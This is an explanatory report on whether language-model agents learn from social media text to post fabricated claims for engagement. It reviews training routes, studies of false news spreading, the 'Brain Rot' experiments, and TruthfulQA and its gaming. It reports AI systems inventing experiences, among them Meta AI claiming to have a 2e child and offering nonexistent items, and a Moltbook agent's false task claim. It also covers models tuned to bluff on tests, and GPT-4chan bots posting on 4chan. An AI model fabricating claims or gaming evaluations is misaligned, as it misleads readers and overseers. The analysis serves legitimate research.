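# Do language model agents learn from social media text to post fabricated claims that attract engagement?

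## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In 2026 a language model agent falsely claimed in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that its owner had given it a 14-file coding task.

A language model is a program that writes by predicting text, and an agent is a language model that can also take actions, in this case by running a social media account. Agents on social networks collect upvotes, replies and followers much as people do, and some of them post about things that never happened. One explanation is that people on social media embellish, that embellished stories attract engagement, and that models trained on those stories now write the same way. This explanation combines the claim that agents fabricate because fabrication draws an audience with the claim that they learned to do so from social media text. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent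 could learn from forums to invent anecdotes and keep inventing them where posts receive no votes, or it could invent things to win votes without having been trained on any forum posts.

### From training text to an account

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For text, the model's task is to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this task as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next if the sequence comes from the same source as the public text of the internet. To write, the program draws one token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

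Pretraining lowers the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. This average has no term for whether a text is true, so each word of an invented account of a day at work counts as much as each word of a sincere one, unless the developers have filtered out either account.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that early models of this kind had no built-in way of following instructions. Developers add one by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen to change the model's behaviour, such as requests paired with good replies. Continual pretraining is also further training, but it keeps the original task of predicting the next token and applies it to new text, such as a year of forum posts, with no example marked as good or bad.

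Training by reward uses the model's own outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how developers trained InstructGPT. People wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and the developers fine-tuned an existing model, GPT-3, on them. People then ranked the model's outputs, and the developers used the rankings to train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers often use a reward model to predict how people would score a text, so that nobody has to read every output. In mathematics and programming, a checker can replace human opinion. A social media post has no correct answer to check against, so the most convenient reward is somebody's reaction to it.

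Developers turn a model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, pursue goals and interact with the world. The model runs in a loop in which it receives text, produces a command or a post, and receives the outcome as more text. Registered agents can post, comment and upvote on Moltbook, which Fortune (2026) likens to the forum site Reddit.

Posting does not alter the model's weights, the numerical connection strengths that training sets. The context, which is the text the model receives, does change from one post to the next. It includes instructions, notes from earlier sessions, other agents' posts, and perhaps the agent's own vote counts. A newly started agent has no past beyond that text and whatever training left in the weights. If its notes mention one day's work on scheduling problems, it can honestly report only one day of experience.

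### Engagement and fabricated claims

Engagement here means countable audience reactions to a post, such as likes, upvotes, replies, shares, clicks and follows. We limit it to countable reactions because a developer can train a model on counts and an agent can read them. It doesn't include whether readers believed the post or benefited from it. The audience need not be human, since an upvote on Moltbook may come from another agent.

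A fabricated claim is a statement that its author presents as fact without any basis, whether or not the author intends to deceive. This excludes fiction and open jokes, which are not presented as fact. An agent that makes up a figure has fabricated it even if the figure happens to be correct. Repeating an error from a news story is not fabrication, because the agent has a basis for the claim, if a poor one.

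### Four kinds of false statement

When a post makes a false claim, readers see only the claim. Four terms could describe it, and more than one can apply at once because each concerns a different property of the claim.

*Hallucination* is the broadest term, covering any false or unsupported statement by a model, whatever its cause. It need not serve a goal, and it can occur even when the training text has no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for pretrained models by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of telling valid statements from errors. The error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in telling them apart. (The bound has correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) For example, birthdays follow no pattern,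 so a model cannot work out one it has not learned, but it has learned that a sentence about a birthday should contain a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the argument implies errors on at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every date in the text is correct.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) coined the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that a model gives because the answer has a high likelihood on the training distribution. For example, a model that has learned its training text well may answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, since people write that. The paper contrasts such answers with mistakes in multiplying large numbers, which a model makes because it has not learned its training text well enough.

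An *invented experience* is a fabricated claim about the speaker's own past. A model could learn to invent experiences from text in which nobody invented anything. For example, thousands of programmers have written that their boss asked them to clean up some code, and most of them presumably told the truth. The same sentence is fabricated when it comes from a model that has no boss and received no such request. It may still be an imitative falsehood under Lin and colleagues' definition, if such sentences are common enough, but it is false because the speaker has changed.

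Whether a statement is a *deliberate lie* depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. The statement is still a lie if it turns out to be true. An honest mistake is not a lie, and neither is a line in a play, unless the actor intends the audience to take it as fact.

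Researchers disagree about whether that definition can apply to a language model. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a model has no literal beliefs or intentions. They argue that, of the human reasons for saying something false, only a tendency to make things up applies directly to a model, although a model can play a character who deceives. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, likewise treats hallucination as error without intent. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief more practically, as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They call a statement a lie when it contradicts that belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use "belief" as shorthand for a combination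 of internal measurements and behaviour under challenge. They concede that the internal measurements may pick up something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

An agent might start a small program in the background and post, about an hour later, that the program has run for three days. This claim is false, so it can be called a hallucination, but that doesn't explain why the agent made it. The agent may have had nothing in its context that gave the time. If a faulty log showed three days, the agent had a basis for its claim and made a mistake rather than a fabrication. Without such a log, the claim is a partly invented experience, because the program is real but the agent made up how long it had run.

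The post and the log are not enough to show that the claim is an imitative falsehood. Programmers often write that things have been running for three days, so imitation is plausible, but Lin and colleagues warn that a model can also give a false answer because of a weakness unrelated to imitation, such as trouble with the wording of a question.

To test for lying, one could ask the model a neutral question in the same context about how long the program has been running. If the answer is "about an hour" each time, the post contradicts what Ren and colleagues would count as the model's belief. If the answers vary, the model has no settled belief for the post to contradict. One would still have to show intent. The traditional definition of lying also excludes statements to an addressee whom the speaker takes for a robot, so a post meant only for other agents would not be a lie, though one meant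 for the people who also read the site could be.

We can ask whether agents fabricate without settling any of this. "Fabricated claim" is the more useful term here because it requires only that the author had no basis for the statement.

### Four routes to a fabricated post

On the *imitation* route, a model would learn to fabricate from pretraining alone. Sturgeon and colleagues summarise a proposal called the persona selection model, which holds that pretraining disposes a model to take on the character of whoever would have written the text. The likely writer of a forum post about programming has a job, colleagues and a story from last week, so a model that continues such a post well will make up a story of that kind.

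In *training on popular posts*, a developer further trains a finished model, by continual pretraining or fine-tuning, on posts that drew many reactions. If embellished posts are over-represented among the popular ones, the training data contains more embellishment than an ordinary sample of posts would. Popularity affects the model only through the choice of text, so the training data need not include vote counts.

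With *audience reward*, readers, or language models standing in for them, judge the model's own drafts, and training makes the preferred kind of draft more probable. Readers who like vivid detail and cannot check it will reward invented detail as readily as real detail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that in ordinary human feedback, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, reward models learn that preference, and training then favours the appearance of confidence over accuracy.

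The *posting incentive* affects what an agent writes without further training, through text the agent reads, such as an instruction to gain followers or its own vote counts. The agent can also keep notes on which posts did well, so its style may drift over days even though its weights don't change.

| Route | What it needs | What it can do without | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Social media text in pretraining | Reward, votes, a goal | A model straight from pretraining invents experiences when it continues a forum post, even with no audience |
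| Training on popular posts | Further training on posts with high engagement | Vote counts while writing | Fabrication rises after this training, and rises more than after training on unpopular posts |
| Audience reward | Training in which an audience's preference sets the reward | Social media text | Fabrication rises as training proceeds, less so if the audience can check facts, and continues when the audience is gone |
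| Posting incentive | A goal or visible reactions in the context | Any new training | The same model fabricates more with the incentive than without it, and stops doing so when the incentive and the notes about it disappear |

If a model fabricates more after training on popular posts, the cause might be their popularity or just that they are social media posts, which are full of first-person stories. To separate these causes, researchers need to train a second model on the same amount of text from unpopular posts about the same subjects.

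Another prediction about imitation follows from Lin and colleagues' reasoning about model size. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so as models grow, they should make fewer errors from poor learning but produce more imitative falsehoods, at least until later training counteracts this.

These routes can work together, and they are not the only ones. Kalai and colleagues describe a source of bluffing that involves neither forums nor audiences. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may be training them to guess, and an agent could carry that habit into its posts.

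### Why the two claims need different evidence

To show that an agent fabricated a claim, one needs the post, a record of what the agent had done and read, and some assurance that the agent wrote the post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that a reader may be unable to tell whether a given Moltbook post was written by a bot or heavily shaped by a person. To show that the agent fabricated the claim for engagement, one must also compare the same model, with the same notes and tools, with and without a reason to seek reactions.

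Researchers cannot learn where the behaviour came from by collecting more such records. They need to hold the situation fixed and vary the training text, ideally by comparing two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included social media. Outside researchers can seldom make a comparison close to this. Shao observes that there is limited information about what data developers use and how those data shape a model, which makes the origin of an error hard to isolate. Researchers can instead train an available model further on posts of their choosing and measure the change. This can establish that such text is able to produce fabrication, but not that it did so in a commercial model with a different history.

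Press accounts tend to skip this step. Fortune presents the imitation route as fact when it describes Moltbook's agents as mimicking how people communicate on Reddit and other forums in their training data. That explanation may well be correct, but the resemblance between the agents' posts and forum posts is weak evidence for it, because a model rewarded by an audience that likes forum-style posts would also learn to write them.

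Asking the agent why it made up a story does not help much either. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a model is supposed to think of an object. If the reply revealing the object is generated again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because the model never settled on one. The agent's explanation for its story may likewise be text generated to fit the conversation so far.

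Even a clear result about incentives would not show where an agent learned to fabricate. Suppose an agent invents experiences only when it can see its vote counts. The votes then explain when it fabricates, but it could already write a convincing story about a refactoring job before it received any votes, and it learned to do so in some part of its training.

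## What a model picks up by imitating social media text

Forum posts are an obvious place for a model to have learned how to write a convincing story about a refactoring job. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-2, write the probability of a text x with tokens s₁ to sₙ as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

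The probability of a post is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A model that gets these token probabilities right for a forum also gets the probabilities of whole posts right, given the thread's title and the replies so far. Its predictions therefore reflect how often people in such threads make things up.

Suppose that 30% of the stories in threads about terrible bosses are invented, and that all the invented stories and only those end with the boss's public humiliation. Let q be the probability that the model gives to such an ending. Its average loss is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.3. At q = 0.1 the loss is 0.76, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Training therefore moves the model towards the forum's own rate of invention, and inventing less often than the forum would raise the loss. In real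 threads, no ending reliably marks a story as invented, but a model can reproduce the mixture of true and invented stories without being able to tell them apart.

The rate also depends on context. A thread about tax deadlines presumably contains fewer made-up stories than one about terrible bosses, and the model can learn a separate rate for each without labels, as long as the words before the story show which kind of thread it is. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2's training text happened to contain sentences in which someone quotes a French phrase and then translates it. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so helps it predict that text. Answering a question with an anecdote is also such a task, and forums contain many examples of it.

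The formula does not include likes. If a story with ten thousand upvotes and a story with none each occur once in the training text, every word in both counts equally. Popularity can affect training only through which texts are included, how many copies of each there are, or something written on the page.

### How popularity gets into the training text

The best-documented influence of social media on a model's training data is as a filter. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which was trained on a collection called WebText. Ordinary scrapes of the web contained too many unintelligible pages, and sorting them by hand would have been exceptionally expensive, so Radford and colleagues relied on Reddit's voters. They collected the outside pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept a page only if the link had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's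 score for votes, which they took as a sign that other users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". None of these criteria requires a page to be accurate, although educational pages are probably more accurate than most. After cleaning, WebText contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, which documents an open replication, praises Reddit for providing "decentralized curation by design".

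GPT-2's training set, WebText, consists of pages that Reddit posts linked to, such as news stories and blog entries, and not the Reddit discussions about them. The threshold of 3 is also too low to select for viral posts, since it only separates links that a few people liked from links that nobody did. WebText shows that developers have used votes to choose training text, but it is weak evidence that a taste for sensational stories influenced the selection.

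Popular stories can also get extra weight in training because people repost and retell them. A story that appears at ten addresses counts ten times in the loss unless the developers remove the duplicates. WebText's developers removed duplicates first by web address and then by rules that they did not publish in full. Matching addresses catches repeated links, but it misses a story that somebody has pasted into a new page or retold in slightly different words.

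Scraped text can also include readers' reactions to a post. If a forum page shows "4,200 points" above a post, the model learns what posts with that score look like, and anyone who later puts "4,200 points" at the top of a prompt is asking for a similar post. If the score appears below the post, the model learns to predict the score from the post. Some authors mention the reaction in the post itself, by adding a note of thanks when it has "blown up". Software that extracts only the main text of a page would drop the score but keep the note.

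Much less is known about recent commercial models because, as Shao observed, developers say little about their data. A 2019 model's training data went through a vote filter, but the data for the model behind a 2026 agent may not have. Even a published list of sources would not settle the matter, because "web pages" can include any amount of forum text. It is reasonable to guess that current models were trained on a great many posts, but how much votes affected the selection is unknown.

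A small calculation shows what is at stake. Take 1,000 stories of one kind, 300 of them invented, and a popularity filter that keeps 20% of the invented stories and 10% of the true ones. The filter keeps 60 invented stories and 70 true ones, so invented stories now make up 46% of the collection instead of 30%. In terms of odds (invented stories divided by true ones),

odds after filtering = odds before × (fraction of invented stories kept ÷ fraction of true stories kept)

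which here is 3/7 × 2 = 6/7. Only the ratio matters, so a filter that keeps 2% and 1% gives the same 46%. Effects of this kind also multiply. If the surviving invented stories occur in 1.5 copies each on average and the true ones in a single copy, the invented share rises to 56%. A filter that favoured true stories by a factor of two would instead lower it from 30% to 18%.

### Are false stories the popular ones?

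All these percentages are made up. The real ratio is hard to measure for invented personal stories, because nobody can check whether a stranger's boss really said what the stranger reports. News is easier to check. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied claims that people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They searched for replies that linked to the website of any of six fact-checking organisations, whose verdicts agreed 95 to 98% of the time. They then traced each reply to the tweet it answered and collected all the retweets of that tweet. This gave them about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets with a single origin), involving about 3 million people.

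True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, even though the accounts that spread false claims had fewer followers and had been on Twitter for less time. After controlling for such differences, a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

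Fact-checkers may choose to check claims that are already spreading. To address this possible bias, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students investigate a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The students worked separately and agreed on 90% of the cascades, and the pattern was nearly identical to that in the fact-checked sample. False news still spread further and faster than true news after bots were removed, so bots did not explain the difference.

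Novelty might explain this. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the topics of each rumour with those of a sample of tweets its spreaders had seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumours differed from those tweets more than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that novelty causes retweets, but the idea fits invented anecdotes well, since someone who makes up a story can choose its ending, unlike someone who reports a real one.

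Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, later reanalysed the spread of true and false news on Twitter. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader simply because they are larger. When Juul and Ugander compared only cascades of the same size, the differences in shape between true and false news disappeared. As Stanford News (2021) illustrates, if a true story and a false one each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by the pattern of sharing. On this account, the two kinds of news spread by much the same mechanism and differ mainly in what Juul and Ugander call "basic infectiousness", roughly how readily each person passes the story on. This is discouraging for efforts to detect false news by the shape of its spread. It changes little for training data, because a popularity filter selects posts by how many people reacted,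 not by how the story reached them.

More seriously, the result may not hold outside Twitter. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers*, a study of vaccine misinformation in a Taiwanese online community, found no significant difference in average reposts between threads with true information (2.39) and threads with misinformation (2.33). People had reposted 15.9% of the true threads at least once, but only 10.3% of the misinformative ones. Posts that the study classed as propaganda spread about twice as much as true information, while those it classed as disinformation spread about half as much.

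How widely a rumour spreads also varies with its wording. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*, a statistical analysis of true and false rumours on social media, found that false rumours spread more widely when their language was positive, and true rumours when it was negative.

In the calculation above, a filter that favoured false stories by 1.7 to 1, in line with the Twitter estimate, would raise an invented share of 30% to 42%. A filter that kept threads somebody had reposted, at the Taiwanese rates, would lower the same 30% to 22%. Neither figure is an estimate for any real training set, since being retweeted is not the same as passing a filter, and a false rumour is not the same as a fabricated claim. Many people who passed on the false news presumably believed it, and Vosoughi and colleagues say nothing about intent. Still, whether a filter raises or lowers the invented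 share is an open question for any given forum, and the common assumption that votes always select for invention goes beyond this evidence.

### A true post becomes false when a model writes it

The share of invented posts matters less for stories about the speaker, because a person's true sentence about "my boss" becomes false when a model writes it. If every post on a forum were true and a model learned to answer questions there exactly as a member would, every story it told about its own boss or daughter would still be false, even though no member had invented anything.

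The truth of a general claim, by contrast, doesn't depend on who writes it. "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" is false in anyone's post. A model that has read only accurate statements about knuckles has no falsehood about them to copy, though it may still make errors of its own, as Kalai and colleagues showed for birthdays.

For example, in April 2024 a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City parents asked whether anyone had experience with a "2e" child, one who is both academically gifted and disabled, in the city's gifted programmes. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, replied "I have a child who is also 2e", according to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*. It named the child's school, praised the staff, and said it had heard mixed reviews of the District 3 programmes, which the parent had also asked about. 404 Media verified that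 the post was real. Newsday (2024), citing screenshots shown to the Associated Press, reported that when group members challenged the chatbot, it apologised and said it was just a large language model without experiences or children.

The same Newsday story describes a second case in a forum near Boston where people give away things they don't need. Exactly an hour after someone posted a request for certain items, Meta's chatbot offered a camera and an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit that I never ended up using". Neither item existed, but never having used something is the sort of detail honest people mention when they give it away.

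Imitation explains both cases well, because each reply is close to what a truthful member would have written, but that doesn't prove imitation was the cause. Meta had trained the assistant further after pretraining, and one of its executives told reporters that some people had found the previous model "a little stiff", so choices made in that later training may have contributed. Separating the two explanations would require putting the same question to the model as it was straight after pretraining.

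Engagement-seeking explains much less. Facebook's help page said the assistant would join a conversation when someone invited it or when a question had gone unanswered for an hour. The hour's gap in the Boston case fits the second rule, so a timer may have triggered the reply. Neither report indicates that the chatbot could see reactions or had been told to seek them. But 404 Media notes that its reply was the top-ranked comment under the parent's question. An invented experience can therefore become prominent without the model aiming for that, and a training dataset that favoured top-ranked comments would be more likely to include it.

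In its apology, the system that had written "I have a child" earlier in the thread wrote "I don't have children." The model produced the most likely continuation each time, since a question to parents is usually answered by a parent, and a chatbot that is challenged usually admits to being one. It had evidently learned that it was a chatbot, but this didn't keep it from claiming to be a parent in its first reply.

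Removing liars' posts from the training data would therefore not stop a model from inventing experiences. Developers would have to act on the honest posts too, for instance by filtering out first-person stories or tagging their source, or else train the model to keep track of who is speaking. For the same reason, an agent's invented story is limited evidence about its training. Invented or popular posts may have had no influence on a post about an imaginary coding task. If popular posts do influence the model, the effect is more likely to appear in the kind of life it makes up, such as whether an invented child merely goes to school or is a misunderstood prodigy. Controlled training on popular tweets comes closer to testing for that effect than reading agents' posts can.

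### TruthfulQA and the model trained on 4chan

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, a well-known test of how often models repeat false claims that people commonly write about the world. They wrote questions that some humans would answer wrongly because of a misconception, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without trying them on the model, for a total of 817 on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories.

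The best model Lin and colleagues tested, GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were less truthful, as the imitation account predicts. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. To check whether the phrasing of the questions explained this, the researchers wrote ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax, and larger models did better than smaller ones on those.

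These results were good evidence in 2021 that imitation produces false statements, but they did not isolate social media as the source. The models were trained on broad collections of web text, and misconceptions such as the belief that a broken mirror brings bad luck are much older than social media.

The following year, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on three and a half years of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for racism and trolling. He then had bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board, where they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). According to the model's documentation (ykilcher, *GPT-4chan*), it "significantly" outperforms GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. This strange result raises the question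 of whether training on one of the internet's least reliable forums made the model more truthful.

The score was real, but it does not support the interpretation. Kilcher emphasised a multiple-choice version of the test, and The Gradient points out that GPT-J, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan all did worse than random guessing on it. The wrong options are popular misconceptions, so a model that has absorbed many of them tends to choose those options. Such a model can improve its score by answering more randomly. Suppose guessing would score 25%, and a model's misconceptions hold it down to 19%. If further training turns a third of its answers into guesses, its score rises to 21%, although it has learned nothing true. The Gradient considers this the most likely explanation and suggests that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score still more, though nobody appears to have tested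 this for the article.

GPT-4chan also scored higher when it had to write out its answers, but a different feature of the test may be responsible. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, as does a true but irrelevant remark. For this reason, they score informativeness separately. GPT-3's best truthfulness score was 58%, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A model trained on short, hostile forum posts may well fail to address the question. In addition, the automatic judge for written answers was a version of GPT-3 trained on other models' answers, which look quite different from 4chan-style replies.

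The episode shows only that training on a forum full of false claims does not automatically make a model repeat the particular false claims that a test asks about. 4chan's falsehoods are mostly not about the topics in TruthfulQA, such as broken mirrors and cracked knuckles. TruthfulQA would also hardly detect invented experiences, because it mostly concerns factual claims about the world. There is a hint that GPT-4chan produced plenty of them. Kilcher told The Verge, as The Gradient quotes him, that people on the board had wondered why somebody from the Seychelles, who was actually his bot, would post everywhere and "make somewhat incoherent statements about themselves".

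Later checks have found more problems with TruthfulQA. For *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), researchers wrote a new set of questions to match TruthfulQA and compared models' scores on the published and unpublished questions. They concluded that "evaluation gaming" was occurring. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (January 2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, reported that a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, which made the right one stand out.

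TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the creators took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options and that earlier results were probably sound. But the new version can also be partly solved without the questions. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs whose surface features were most revealing left 476 of 790. On those, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, while the ranking of real models stayed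 largely the same.

High scores on TruthfulQA are therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped imitating falsehoods, although comparisons between models may still mean something. By 2025 the most capable models were often the most truthful ones on the test, partly because of later training that aims at truthful answers. The test's creators judged that the strongest model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. They also report that larger models now seem to do better even straight from pretraining, which is the opposite of what would be expected from the imitation account, but they do not know whether this would hold in a rigorous test with written answers. The improvement may have come about because models were trained on the test and discussions of it, or because larger models became better at recognising when a question calls for a careful answer. Models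 straight from pretraining still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so what developers do after pretraining seems to matter a great deal for whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

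## Further training on popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came close to making the needed comparison between training on popular posts and training on unpopular ones, using posts from Twitter (now X). They hypothesized that trivial online content harms language models, as too much of it is said to dull people's minds. They tested reasoning, memory for long texts, safety and personality, but not whether a model makes up claims when it posts, so the study bears on fabrication only indirectly.

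### How the experiment worked

Xing and colleagues built two pairs of training sets from a pool of 1 million posts. In the engagement pair, the "junk" set contained posts of under 30 tokens with a popularity above 500, and the control set contained posts of over 100 tokens with a popularity of 0. They calculated popularity from counts of likes, reposts, replies and quotes. They also selected posts by length because an author's fame alone can make a poorly written post popular, and they wanted posts whose content draws people in. They treated shortness as a rough sign of thin content.

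For the content pair, a GPT model labelled each post as junk or high-quality. Its instructions defined junk as conspiracy theories, unsupported assertions, clickbait, very brief posts and posts that show off an ideal life, and high-quality posts as those that were accurate, well-sourced or thoughtful. Its labels matched human judges' labels 76% of the time.

The researchers then trained four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 3 4B. They continued pretraining each model for three passes over about 1.2 million tokens of posts. To test whether more junk had a larger effect, they varied its share from 0% to 100% while keeping the amount of text the same. They then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 ordinary instructions with replies, because a model just trained on raw tweets follows instructions badly and would fail many tests for that reason alone. As a baseline,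 they gave the original models the same instruction tuning without training them on any posts.

### What changed

The clearest effect was on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. When asked to think step by step, Llama 3 8B answered 72.1% correctly after training on long posts with no reactions and 57.2% after training on short popular posts. The baseline scored 77.2%. Accuracy fell gradually at first, to 69.3% when half of the text was short popular posts, and then by another 12 points when all of it was. Most of the wrong answers came from models that answered without reasoning first.

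The models also became worse at using information in a long text. One task requires a model to find all the variables in a passage that share a given value. Llama scored 98.3% at baseline, 86.3% after training on the control posts and 22.4% after training on the short popular ones.

To test safety, Xing and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and had GPT-4o rate how dangerous the replies were. The risk score, where higher is worse, was 61.4 at baseline, 68.0 after the control posts and 88.8 after the short popular posts. The score hardly moved at 20% junk, jumped to 89.0 at 50% and then stayed about level.

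The paper uses its most colourful language for the personality scores, which need the most careful interpretation. They come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks what to do in a described situation. Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 at baseline, 39.7 with the control posts and 75.7 with the short popular ones. About half of the total rise therefore also occurred with the control posts, which were long and had no likes. Narcissism followed a different pattern, falling from 33.5 at baseline to 21.9 with the control posts but rising to 47.0 with the popular ones.

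Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. The reasoning result held for all of them, with drops of 4 to 7 points in the three Qwen models, but the personality result did not. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, psychopathy rose only from 0.3 to 1.1. The trait closest to this report's subject is Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people. Compared with the control, it rose in Llama (23.7 to 33.0) and Qwen 3 4B (18.0 to 26.1) but fell slightly in both Qwen 2.5 models. Because the direction of the effect varied between models, it is weak evidence that training on popular posts makes models more manipulative.

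### Popularity, length or just tweets?

The two engagement sets differ in both popularity and length, so either could be responsible. To separate them, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on sets of posts chosen by popularity alone or by length alone. Popular posts lowered reasoning accuracy by 16.6 points compared with posts that had no reactions, while short posts lowered it by 10.0 points compared with long ones. On the long-text tasks, length had a slightly larger effect than popularity (16.9 points against 13.7). On AdvBench, the gap was much larger, with short posts raising the risk score by 28.6 points and popular posts by 6.4. The 6.4-point increase may mean little, because the scores of the three control groups in this comparison ranged from 61.2 to 68.0.

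According to the paper's abstract, a post's popularity indicates the damage better than its length does. The paper's figures support this for the reasoning test but not for the other two.

The effect of popularity on reasoning seems to be separate from length. Posts with a popularity above 500 made up 2.84% of the pool by number and 2.86% by tokens, so they were about average in length. Posts with no reactions made up 42.68% by number but 38.99% by tokens, so they were a little shorter than average. If the training sets resembled the pool in length, the popular posts were slightly longer than those with no reactions, and shortness can't explain why they did more harm. Something else associated with popularity might explain it, such as the subject or the kind of account, since the researchers did not match the sets on either.

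Another problem is that the original control set was unusual. Only 1.3% of the posts in the pool were longer than 100 tokens, and 14.1% of the control set was exact duplicates, compared with 5.1% of the junk set. Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama on two more sets of the same size, one a random sample of tweets and the other a sample of C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages.

| Text used for further training of Llama 3 8B | Science questions with reasoning (% correct) | Long-text tasks (% correct) | AdvBench risk (higher is worse) |
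|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on random tweets produced about 70% of the gap between the original control and the short popular posts on the long-text tasks and AdvBench, and about a third of the gap on reasoning. Very few random tweets are popular, but about half are short, so most of the harm on the first two measures seems to come from training on tweets at all. Training on web pages also lowered the reasoning score by more than 10 points compared with no further training, about half the drop from the short popular posts. Comparing only the junk-trained model with the baseline would have made all of this harm look like an effect of popularity.

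*LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!*, the version submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, described the experiments as a way "to causally isolate data quality". The latest abstract drops that phrase and says that the social effects of data "could be a causal driver" of the decline, which fits the table better.

It is also unclear how model size affects the results. Xing and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and its accuracy on the harder science questions, without the prompt to reason, fell from 57.8% to 52.7%. They reported no control for that model, so further training of any kind may have caused some of the fall.

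### Attempts at repair

If the models had only picked up a habit of giving short answers, reminding them to think should have fixed the problem. Xing and colleagues showed Llama a critique of its failed reasoning and asked for a new answer. When Llama wrote the critique itself, it made even more errors than before. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote it, after six rounds Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the baseline did.

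More training only partly repaired the models. The researchers increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts. In the best repaired models, the gap below the baseline shrank from 20.0 points to 17.3 on reasoning and from 22.9 to 9 on the long-text tasks. Continual pretraining on clean web pages helped less than instruction tuning.

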